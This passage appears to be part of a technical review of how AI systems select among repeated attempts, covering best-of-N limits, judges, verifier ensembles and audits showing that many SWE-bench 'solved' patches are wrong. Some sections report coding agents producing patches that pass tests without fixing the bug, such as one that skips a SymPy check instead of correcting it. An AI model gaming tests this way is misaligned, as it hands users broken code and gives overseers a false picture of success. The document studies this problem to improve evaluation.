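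Two quantities determine how small the regret can be. The scorer's error ε is the root mean square difference between score and true reward over the model's own responses. The coefficient C measures how rarely the model produces what the target would, and is the average of π*(y)/π(y) over responses drawn from π*. Huang and colleagues call C a coverage coefficient, but it differs from the coverage that pass@k measures, and a larger C is worse. If the target consists of the model's own correct answers and the model is right with probability p, C is 1/p, so a model that is right 5% of the time has a C of 20.

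They prove that for any method there are problems on which its regret is at least ¼ · ε√C, however much compute it uses. This is because ε is an average over everything the model writes, so it can be small even when the scorer makes large errors on rare responses. If the good responses make up a share 1/C of the output, the scorer can be wrong by ε√C on every one of them, and the mean squared error is still only (ε√C)²/C = ε². With C = 20 and ε = 0.05, the scorer could misjudge every correct answer by 0.22. A scorer's average accuracy is therefore least informative on hard tasks, where good responses are rare and selection matters most.

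Best-of-N has a further weakness. It can make a response up to N times as likely as the model does, and it comes close to this factor for the responses with the highest scores. It can therefore concentrate on a share 1/N of the responses that the scorer overrates by as much as ε√N. Up to a constant, Huang and colleagues bound its regret by

C · ln(1/ε) / N + ε√N.

The first term shrinks as N grows, because the batch is more likely to include a good response. The second term grows with N, because the batch is also more likely to include a response that the scorer overrates. This growth is not just an artifact of the proof, since the regret on some constructed problems does increase in proportion to ε√N, up to logarithmic factors.

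The best compromise is N ≈ (C/ε)^(2/3), again ignoring logarithms. With this N, the regret shrinks only as ε^(2/3) when the scorer improves, whereas the lower bound shrinks as ε. When ε is 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046, nearly five times ε.

Best-of-N does better when the target never makes any response far more likely than the model does. Tasks with simple right or wrong answers meet this condition. Setting N to about C · ln(1/ε) then brings the regret within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound. With C = 20 and ε = 0.05, that is about 60 attempts. In practice, a user knows neither C nor ε, and both vary from prompt to prompt.

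### Limiting the influence of the highest scores

To avoid the decline, Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that they call inference-time pessimism. It looks for the distribution of responses that maximizes the average score minus β times a penalty for departing from the model's own distribution. The penalty is the χ²-divergence, which is half the average of (π′(y)/π(y) − 1)² over the model's responses, where π′ is the new distribution. The solution multiplies each response's probability by a weight:

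w(y) = max(0, (score(y) − λ)/β).

The algorithm uses N responses to estimate the cutoff λ, the value that makes the weights average 1. It then goes through responses one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

Suppose that out of 1,000 responses, one bad response scores 1.0 because of a scorer error, 99 good ones score 0.9, and 900 poor ones score 0.4. Best-of-1,000 always picks the bad response. With β = 0.05, the cutoff is about 0.401, so the bad response gets a weight of about 12, each good one a weight of about 10, and the poor ones a weight of zero. The algorithm therefore picks the bad response only 1.2% of the time and a good one otherwise. It still favors higher scores, but it can't make any response more than about 1/β times as likely as it was under the model, however large N is.

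If β is close to ε/√C, the regret is at most a constant times ε√C, which matches the lower bound. Once N is somewhat above 1/β, extra attempts cannot weaken this guarantee. The user has to choose β without knowing ε or C, but a poor choice does not get worse with more compute.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on three sets of questions, using up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single answer for one small model, Phi-3-Mini, on GSM8K:

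| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, choosing from 8,192 answers gave worse results than generating just one. Pessimism prevented the loss, but its gain was no larger than the margin of error. With the two largest reward models, the methods were practically tied. Accuracy improved far more with a better reward model than with a better algorithm. This was true even though pessimism had an advantage in the comparison, since the researchers tuned β for each case but kept N at 8,192.

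### Recognizing a correct attempt

A proof in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* shows why a selector needs a signal beyond the attempts. In a simplified version, a task has 100 possible actions, of which 99 work and one fails, and the model picks among them at random, so nearly every attempt succeeds. To beat chance when comparing action 3 with action 7, a judge would have to favor 7 when 3 fails and 3 when 7 fails. The model's attempts look the same in both cases, so no judge can do this from the attempts alone, however many it sees.

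If outside information makes a judge even slightly more likely to pick a correct attempt over a wrong one, repeating the comparison can make the judge more reliable. Suppose the judge picks the correct attempt with probability ½ + σ, where σ is its *edge*. If r votes have independent errors, their majority picks the wrong attempt with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). This is Condorcet's theorem applied to the judge instead of the model. With k attempts, at least one of them correct, the system can compare every pair this way and deliver the attempt that wins the most comparisons. It then delivers a wrong attempt with probability at most k² · e^(−2rσ²).

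The number of votes needed depends heavily on the edge. Keeping this bound below 5% with eight attempts takes 23 votes per pair from a judge that is right 90% of the time, about 360 from one that is right 60% of the time, and about 2,240 from one that is right 54% of the time. The bound is conservative, so fewer votes are usually enough, but the number always grows as 1/σ².

All of this assumes that, for every pair, the judge is more likely to pick the better attempt than the worse one, and that its errors are independent across repeated comparisons. But a language model that rereads the same two code changes is likely to misunderstand them in the same way.

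### A small model choosing among its own fixes

The researchers tested this with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The model wrote eight fixes for each bug. Critics then read the bug report with one fix at a time and predicted whether the fix would work. A judge, also GPT-5.4 nano, compared the remaining fixes in pairs, once in each order. A fix won only if the judge picked it both times, so being listed first gave no advantage.

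A single run solved 67.0% of the bugs, the eight runs together covered 79.0%, and the selected fixes solved 76.4%. The paper reports that selection recovered 78.3% of the gap, using a separate single run as the baseline. The eight fixes averaged 68.4%, and with that baseline the recovery is about 75%. Both figures are high for a model judging its own fixes.

More voting barely helped. With comparisons alone, the selected attempts solved 75.5% of the bugs with one vote per pair, 76.2% with three or five, and 75.9% with 15. If the judge's errors had been independent, 15 votes should have closed much more of the remaining gap to 79.0%. The judge therefore seems to repeat most of its remaining errors from vote to vote.

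Dropping only the fixes that all five critics rejected raised the success rate from 75.8% to 76.4%. Requiring all five to approve gave only 76.0%, because each extra critic is another chance to reject a correct fix. How the system combined the comparisons mattered more than how strict the critics were. A knockout tournament, in which one wrong comparison can eliminate a correct fix, had a success rate of only 74.6%.

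Writing the eight fixes cost about $0.90 per bug, and judging them with one comparison vote per pair added $0.07. The total was close to the $1.05 reported for a single run of the much larger Claude Opus 4.5, which also solved 76.4%. The two cost figures come from different setups, but they suggest that repeated sampling with a small model can match a larger model at a similar price, though it did not clearly save money here.

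### Scores against comparisons

A judge that scores attempts one at a time may give many of them the same top mark. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* measured this on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, with answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and judgments from Qwen3-1.7B:

| Answers per question | Majority vote | Critics' score | Pairwise comparison | Coverage | Questions with a tie for the critics' top score |
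|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.1% | – | 49.1% | 49.1% | – |
| 2 | 49.6% | 57.0% | 60.2% | 63.6% | 56% |
| 4 | 59.7% | 61.2% | 69.7% | 75.0% | 80% |
| 8 | 66.9% | 62.8% | 75.5% | 83.6% | 93% |

With eight answers, pairwise comparisons recover 77% of the possible gain, voting recovers 52%, and the critics' scores recover 40%. The critics do better than voting with two answers but worse with eight, because their scores tie on nearly every question. Comparing two answers directly forces the judge to look for a difference between them.

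However, the judge, Qwen3-1.7B, used 98% of all the tokens in this experiment and may well be better at math than the model whose answers it judged. Some of the gain probably comes from the judge solving the problems itself. On difficult MATH problems, the same judge recovered 85% of the possible gain for a 3-billion-parameter model.

### Letting the judge see the code

Recovery was lower for other models' bug fixes. With three comparison votes per pair and no critics, it was 69% for GPT-5.4 nano, 58% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 46% for Qwen3.6-27B and 27% for Gemma-4-31B. As a critic, Qwen3.6-27B approved 94% of correct fixes but rejected only 4% of wrong ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that a fix was correct.

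To isolate the effect of information, the researchers kept the same eight fixes from Qwen3.6-27B and gave the judge, the same model, access to the repository as well as the bug report and the two fixes. When it chose a winner, it was right 63% of the time, up from 56%. It also declared many ties, so its edge was smaller than these figures suggest, but that edge rose from 0.04 to 0.09. The share of bugs solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, and the reported gap recovery from 24% to 40%. Judging also became much slower.

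The exact recovery figures are doubtful. They imply that 63% of the fixes in the pool work, but elsewhere the same paper gives 66.4% for this model's fixes. With 66.4% as the baseline, recovery would rise from about 5% to 25%. The benefit of repository access is similar with either baseline, because coverage stayed at 79.2% and the success rate rose by 2.6 points.

The paper also describes several cases in which a judge was useless or harmful:

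- On Gemma-4-31B's bug fixes, the judge solved 61.0%, while simply choosing the shortest fix solved 62.8%. The shortest fix was a terrible choice for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, however, at 29.4% against 53.8% for a random one.
- On CommonGen, which asks for text that includes certain required concepts, comparisons lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%. The judge's preferences didn't match the requirement.
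- On Blocksworld, a planning puzzle, a simple program that checks plans reached 99.0%, the same as the full panel of critics and judges. The panel used 114 million tokens, compared with 18 million for writing five plans per puzzle and checking them.
- On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, running the public example tests solved 75.2% and so did the judge.

There is little reason to use a judge if a reliable check exists that takes little compute. Without such a check, testing the judge against a simple rule first is worthwhile, because which rule works can differ between models.

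### Combining weak verifiers

A system can ask many different judges instead of asking one judge more often, but the bad judges may outweigh the good ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question 100 times on four benchmarks of math, science and general knowledge. On average, a single answer was right 68.4% of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest average score from ten highly ranked reward models raised this to only 69.1%. A plain average counts all verifiers equally, even though their individual success rates differed by as much as 37.5 points.

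Their method, Weaver, turns each verifier's score into a yes or no and gives more accurate verifiers more weight. Measuring accuracy normally takes a large set of labeled answers, but Weaver infers most of it from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose three verifiers make independent errors and each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. If verifiers i and j have accuracies a_i and a_j, the chance that they agree minus the chance that they disagree is

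c_ij = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1).

With three verifiers there are three such equations, and solving them gives (2a_1 − 1)² = c_12 · c_13 / c_23. If verifiers 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66% and 2 and 3 agree 62%, then c_12, c_13 and c_23 are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. This gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% for verifiers 1, 2 and 3, without any labeled answers. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would also satisfy the equations, so the method has to assume that most verifiers are better than chance.

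Weaver solves a more general version, in which a verifier can be better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones. It fits all pairs of verifiers at once, then computes the probability that each answer is correct. With 33 reward models and judges, Weaver chose a right answer 87.7% of the time. Coverage was 91.9%, so it recovered about 82% of the possible gain. Majority voting recovered 16%, and the top-ranked reward model on a public leaderboard recovered 18%.

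These results depend on a few labels and several design choices. Weaver needs some labeled questions to estimate how often the answers are right and to set the score at which each verifier's output counts as a yes. In one set of tests, accuracy was 79.0% with a fixed threshold, 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions and 87.5% with labels for 5%. In another, removing verifiers that accepted or rejected nearly every answer raised accuracy by about six points. Someone with a new task would have to make these choices without a benchmark to check them against.

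The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, because different language models often make the same mistakes. Two verifiers that share a bias will often agree, and Weaver's equations can then overestimate their accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found diminishing gains from adding verifiers, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions. When an 8-billion-parameter model generated the answers and no verifier was larger than that, Weaver reached 70.0% accuracy, although coverage was 97.4%.

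Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut verification compute by more than 99.9%. They trained it on 80% of each benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, so it is specialized to those benchmarks and would need new training for a different kind of task.

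### Checklists and tests written after reading the code

In the bug-fixing experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, the best selector was a checklist that Claude wrote after exploring the code. Its requirements cover which files should change, what the bug report asks for, whether the fix avoids cheating or needless edits, and how the program should behave when it runs. Each requirement has a weight from 1 to 3, and a fix's score is the total weight of the requirements it meets divided by the total weight of all requirements.

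Much of the advantage comes from letting the checklist writer see the code. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the checklist from the bug report alone, success on Qwen3-32B's fixes fell by four points to 36.6%, slightly below the 37.1% that GPT-5 reached by scoring each fix without a checklist. On Qwen3-Coder's fixes, success fell by only 1.4 points. Checklists written without the code were often too vague to distinguish between the fixes, with items such as whether a change touched the right part of the program.

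The strength of the model that writes the checklist matters even more. On Qwen3-Coder's fixes, checklists by the best commercial models led to about 54% success. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the checklists itself, success was about 45%, a recovery of only about 21%. The model that marks the fixes matters less, since replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini lowered success by less than two points. This suggests paying for a strong model to write the checklist once per bug and using a cheaper one to mark the fixes. Writing a checklist and marking 16 fixes cost about $0.29 per bug, compared with $0.52 for writing and running new tests.

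Weaker models may do better with tests if each fix is also checked against tests from other runs. In *Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-27B worked on each SWE-bench Verified bug eight times. In each run, it wrote a fix, tests meant to reveal the bug, and tests to catch damage to other features. The system then ran the tests from all eight runs on every fix and chose the fix with the best weighted pass rate.

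The average run solved 67.7% of the bugs, or about 338 of 500, and 408 were solved by at least one of the eight runs. On the team's own grading, scoring each fix only with the tests from its own run and picking the best solved 346, barely more than the average run, while scoring with the tests from all eight runs solved 376. If a run's fix is based on a misreading of the bug, its tests probably are too, so the fix passes them. Tests from other runs may be based on a correct reading, in which case the wrong fix can fail them.

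Part of that gain came from sorting the fixes by size, however, since taking the first one without running any tests solved 362 bugs. For 304 of the 495 bugs with usable results, at least two different fixes tied for the top test score, and the system chose the shorter one. Under the official grading, the system solved 374 bugs, or 74.8%, a recovery of about 51%.

### What the recovery figures can be used for

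| Selector | Who judged | Who made the attempts | Average attempt | Selected | Coverage | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver | 33 open models | Llama 3.3 70B, 100 answers | 68.4% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 82% |
| Pairwise comparison | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 8 answers | 49.1% | 75.5% | 83.6% | 77% |
| Critics, then comparison | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 nano, 8 bug fixes | 68.4% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 75% |
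| Checklist | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B, 16 bug fixes | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 63% |
| Tests from all runs | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-27B, 8 bug fixes | 67.7% | 74.8% | 81.6% | 51% |
| Judge's score | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B, 16 bug fixes | 22.6% | 37.1% | 51.4% | 50% |

The methods in this table can't be ranked against each other, because the tasks, judges and attempts all differ. Checklists recover less than pairwise comparison here, but they were used to pick correct fixes from a model that was wrong more than three quarters of the time. Selectors can be compared fairly only when they choose from the same attempts. In those comparisons, the better selector usually had more evidence: a second attempt for comparison, more verifiers with sensible weights, tests from other runs or the code itself.

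Gap recovery also leaves out the tasks that no selector could have solved. GPT-5.4 nano's system failed on 118 bugs, and for 105 of them none of the eight fixes was correct, so a perfect selector would have solved only 13 more. With the checklist, Qwen3-32B's system failed on 297 bugs, and 243 of those had no correct fix among the 16 attempts. For both systems, most of the remaining failures need a model that writes better fixes.

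## Wrong answers that pass the check

The simplest way to use a verifier is to keep making attempts until one passes. A *false positive* is a wrong attempt that the verifier accepts. Retrying can't remove false positives, because the system stops at the first accepted attempt, even if it is wrong.

### One verifier, three tasks

As before, let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, an accepted attempt is correct with probability

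τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

This formula doesn't include the number of earlier rejections, so the delivered error rate in the bug example was the same after ten attempts as after one.

The formula is easier to use as odds. Before the check, the odds that an attempt is correct are p to 1 − p, and an acceptance multiplies them by τ/f. The verifier in the table accepts 95% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones, so an acceptance multiplies the odds by 19.

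| Chance that an attempt is correct | Odds before the check | Odds after acceptance | Accepted result is correct | Average attempts until acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 95% | 2 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 19 to 9 | 68% | 7 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 19 to 99 | 16% | 17 |

On the hardest task, the system makes 17 attempts on average before this verifier accepts one, and the accepted answer is wrong about five times in six, even though most people would call the verifier 95% accurate. For 95% of accepted answers on that task to be correct, the verifier could accept only about one in 2,000 wrong attempts.

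Limiting the number of attempts limits the harm from false positives. Iyengar proves that the success rate after N attempts is at most N·f below what it would be if the verifier accepted the same correct attempts and rejected every wrong one. If f is 0.1%, ten attempts lose at most one percentage point to false positives. At 1,000 attempts the bound reaches 100 percentage points and no longer guarantees anything.

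### Why later acceptances deserve less trust

A user rarely knows p for a particular task, but the number of rejections is evidence about it. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with p = 50%, and half are hard, with p = 1%, and the same verifier checks both. It accepts 50% of attempts at an easy task but only 5.9% of attempts at a hard one. After four attempts, 6% of the easy tasks and 78% of the hard ones still have no accepted answer.

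| Attempt | Hard tasks among those still open | Accepted result is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 87% |
| 2nd | 65% | 81% |
| 3rd | 78% | 72% |
| 4th | 87% | 60% |
| 5th | 93% | 48% |
| 10th | over 99% | 18% |

In general, if tasks of type i make up a share w_i of the total and the verifier accepts an attempt at one of them with probability s_i, an acceptance on attempt k is correct with probability

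Σ w_i (1 − s_i)^(k − 1) τp_i / Σ w_i (1 − s_i)^(k − 1) s_i.

In our example this falls toward 16%, the figure for the hard tasks alone. Recording the attempt number is easy, so a system that retries should report it with every result.

### When to stop

Let a correct result be worth 1, let a wrong one cost c, and let declining the task be worth nothing. If q_k is the chance that an acceptance on attempt k is correct, delivering that result is worth q_k − c(1 − q_k) on average. This is positive only if

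q_k > c / (1 + c).

Because q_k falls with every rejection, the system should stop before the first attempt whose q_k is below this threshold. In our example, if a wrong result does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 50% and the system should make at most four attempts. If a wrong result does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80% and the system should make at most two. If it does eight times as much, even an answer accepted on the first attempt isn't reliable enough, so the system shouldn't try at all. The system should keep going indefinitely only if a wrong result does less than about a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good.

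This assumes that attempts are free. If they aren't, another attempt is worth making only if the chance that the verifier accepts it, times the average value of an accepted result, exceeds its cost. The fourth attempt has a 12% chance of acceptance. If a wrong result loses as much value as a correct one adds, an accepted result from that attempt is worth on average about 0.21 times as much as a correct one, so the attempt is worth making only if it costs less than about 2.4% of the value of a correct result.

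### Weak models and weak tests

In 2024, the steady rise of coverage with more attempts suggested that a weak model could match a strong one if it tried often enough. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this idea with imperfect verifiers. (The paper first appeared under the title *Inference Scaling fLaws*.)

They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems that each have an extended version with many more tests. The original tests served as the verifier, and the extended tests determined whether an accepted program was correct. Most models made at least 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem and 50 at each MBPP problem.

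Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. One model had to write a program that returned only the positive numbers in a list. Its program also cut off their decimals, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Even with unlimited attempts, a model's success rate can't exceed the share of its test-passing programs that are correct. For several of the weaker models, this share was below GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate, so they couldn't match GPT-4o using those tests, however much compute they used.

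Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty, and computed the average reward for up to 200 attempts. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in that comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. More attempts eventually lowered the reward even when compute use was not counted against it.

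They attribute this to the mix of easy and hard tasks. They estimated that 58% of HumanEval problems were easy for Llama 3.1 8B, and that it solved these 87% of the time and the rest 13% of the time. The tests accepted every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. With these numbers, an accepted program is correct 84% of the time on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third, a much faster decline than in our example. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the model should stop after two attempts.

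The best number of attempts isn't always small. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of false positives rose much more slowly with extra attempts, and the best number was far higher when false positives did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The effect also came largely from problems with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct.

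The upper limit follows from the formula and applies to any model, but the optimum of five attempts describes 2024 models on short problems.

### Do stronger models fool the tests more?

Iyengar reanalyzed the same data and found what looks like the opposite. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an old, weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the tests nearly always accepted a larger share of the wrong programs from the more accurate models.

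Both results can be true because Iyengar measured the share of wrong attempts that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing attempts that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, while a strong model is right 85% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs. If every correct program passes, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are right, compared with 95% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

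An estimate of f from one model therefore can't be reused for its successor. If a verifier gives scores, adjusting its threshold for each model can partly correct for the difference, but a test suite that only passes or fails a program has no threshold to adjust. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong math answers more often from a 70-billion-parameter Llama than from an 8-billion-parameter one. After Iyengar adjusted each threshold so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 did, about what chance would produce.

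A *ROC curve* plots τ against f for every threshold a scoring verifier could use. The acceptance formula depends on τ and f only through their ratio, τ/f, which is the slope of the line from the origin to the chosen point on the curve. A stricter threshold helps if it makes this line steeper, but it requires more attempts. *ROC-n-reroll* (2026) proves that the curve's shape determines accuracy on each task, both for retrying and for best-of-N, and that retrying is more accurate for the same compute.

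Other studies disagree about how much verifiers can improve a model's results. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that verifier-guided search helped two 7-billion-parameter models when they made few attempts but did worse than plain repeated sampling when they made many. The verifiers misranked some candidates, much like the overoptimized scorers in best-of-N. By contrast, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, got sustained gains from more sampling when the model also checked its own answers. With this method, Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed o1-Preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

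This last result is consistent with the limit that Stroebl and colleagues found. They kept the tests fixed and increased only the number of attempts, while Zhao and colleagues also spent compute on checking. A better check raises τ/f, which raises the limit.

### Running the check again

Repeating a check helps if its errors are random. On the hardest task in our first table, a single acceptance is right 16% of the time. If the verifier's errors are independent between runs, each further acceptance multiplies the odds that the attempt is correct by 19. Two acceptances of the same attempt are then right 78% of the time, and three are right 99% of the time. About 14% of correct attempts fail to get all three, but the system can replace them with new attempts.

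Running the same unit tests three times on the same program, however, nearly always gives the same verdict. A test suite with no decimal inputs will miss the decimal bug on every run. Three passes then give no more evidence than one, and the accepted result is still right only 16% of the time.

A second check with independent errors can also make late acceptances more reliable. With the mixed tasks above, an answer accepted on the fifth attempt is correct 48% of the time. If a different verifier, as good as the first but with unrelated errors, also accepts it, this rises to 95%. In practice, it is hard to find a verifier whose errors are unrelated to the first's.

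Language models used as judges fall between these extremes. Iyengar gives each attempt its own probability q of being accepted by a single judge call. As the number of calls grows, their majority accepts nearly every attempt with q above one half and rejects nearly every attempt with q below it. More calls therefore correct the judge's occasional errors on an attempt, but make an error nearly certain when the judge is wrong about that attempt more than half the time.

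Let T_k and F_k be the chances that a majority of k calls accepts a correct attempt and a wrong one. Extra calls make accepted results more trustworthy on a task only if F_k/F_1 is smaller than T_k/T_1, meaning that acceptances of wrong attempts grow by a smaller factor than acceptances of correct ones. Iyengar tested this with eight judge models, picking one at random for each call:

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
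|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of correct answers, nine calls instead of one | +3% | +7% |
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | +5% | −25% |
| Tasks on which accepted answers became less trustworthy | 61% | at most 14% |
| Change in success rate with 64 answers per question | almost none | +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a vote among judges mostly confirmed those errors. Extra judge calls helped on GPQA, where a majority was less likely to accept a wrong answer. The eight judges were different models, so the shared errors on MATH-500 show that using several models doesn't guarantee independent checks.

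An evaluator can test in advance whether repeating a check will catch more wrong answers by running it several times on each wrong attempt in a sample of problems with known answers. If the false acceptances are concentrated on a few attempts rather than scattered across many, a different kind of check is a better use of the budget than more runs of the same one.

### When attempts respond to the check

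After a failed test, coding agents usually read the error message and revise the program rather than start over. This makes the next attempt more likely to pass, but not necessarily more likely to be correct.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, audited 33 studies and technical reports on how researchers decide whether a patch, or proposed code change, is correct. One of the studies measured the effect of revising patches against tests that a model had written. It compared patches that passed the generated tests before and after revision, using hidden tests to find the wrong ones:

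| Model | Passing patches before revision | Of these, wrong | Passing patches after revision | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision gave each model a net gain of 22 passing patches, but wrong patches made up 14 of that gain for one model and 13 for the other. The number of correct patches still rose by eight and nine, so whether revision was worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong patch does.

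Automated repair programs had this problem before language models. Wu and colleagues describe work by Long and Rinard on two such programs, SPR and Prophet, which searched through large sets of possible edits. Wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the programs accepted an early patch that passed, enlarging the search made them find fewer correct fixes. In another early setup, the PHP interpreter under repair helped run the tests that judged it.

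Checking partial answers adds another risk, because scoring errors at each step can accumulate. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) construct examples in which tiny scoring errors ruin a long answer, and show that letting the search undo earlier steps can prevent this.

### How many "solved" bugs are solved?

SWE-bench Verified counts a bug as fixed if the patch passes the project's tests for that bug. Several studies have since checked such patches more thoroughly, and all found false positives.

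Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three coding agents. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches failed at least one.

They then had GPT-4o mini write tests that pass with the developers' fix and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. They ran each of these tests 20 times with both patches to remove flaky tests, which can pass or fail at random. The remaining tests showed that 260 of the 877 patches behaved differently from the developers' fix.

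In one case, the algebra library SymPy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user switched off automatic evaluation. The agent's patch removed the error by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off. It passed the benchmark's tests, but with the patch SymPy would also accept points with imaginary coordinates.

Different behavior isn't always wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They were uncertain about the other 51 because the bug report didn't make clear what the program should do. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, counting every uncertain patch as correct. If all the uncertain ones were wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

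In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests instead. Their system first wrote tests for code that the developers' fix affects but the old tests didn't reach. A model then wrote plausible but faulty versions of the fix, and the system added tests until it could reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The tests of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, needed strengthening about as often, so harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests.

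Some of these rejections are debatable. In one example, 25 patches failed because they passed a database password to another program without first converting it to text. That is an error if the password is a number, but Yu and colleagues don't mention numeric passwords in their summary of the task.

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its patches passed the benchmark's tests on 85.0% of the 500 bugs. For each passing patch, an AI auditor then tried to write a test that the patch would fail but the developers' fix would pass. Patches for only 58.2% of the bugs also passed this audit.

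| Study | Passing patches | Stricter check | Patches that failed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | All of the project's own tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | Generated tests, comparison with the developers' fix | 29.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | Strengthened tests | 19.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | 425 | AI auditor, comparison with the developers' fix | 32% |

Only the first row counts patches that are almost certainly wrong. The other rows include an unknown number of valid alternatives, because the new tests used the developers' fix as the standard. The agents and patches also differ between rows, so the table doesn't show a trend over time. Probably at least one passing patch in ten is wrong, and perhaps as many as three in ten.

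These figures are the share of passing patches that are wrong, mostly from systems that submitted one patch per bug. The share should be higher for an agent that retries until the tests pass, because patches that pass on later attempts are disproportionately for hard bugs. None of these studies tests for the other reasons maintainers reject passing code.

### Stricter tests also reject valid fixes

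A benchmark's tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

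For one bug, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a correct fix that uses another name fails immediately. OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, so the flaw rate of 59.4% among them doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the flawed problems, about 82 of them, make up at least 16% of the benchmark's 500.

Stroebl and colleagues consider wrongly rejected attempts less serious than false positives because the system can always try again. This is true when the verifier rejects correct attempts at random, but if the tests demand an unstated function name, retrying mostly amounts to guessing the name. Memory of the published solution can also help a model pass such a test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a required parameter from the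 software's release notes.

Adding tests can introduce the same flaw. According to Wu and colleagues, the *SWE-ABS* team inspected all 500 tasks and found that 53 had new tests tied to details of the developers' fixes. The team revised or removed those tests before computing the results above.

A filter that catches many wrong patches can still make results worse overall. Wu and colleagues report that ten repair tools together ranked a correct patch first in 176 cases. A filter called PATCH-SIM reduced this to 127 because it threw out correct patches along with wrong ones. Another filter, PRISM, raised it to 185.

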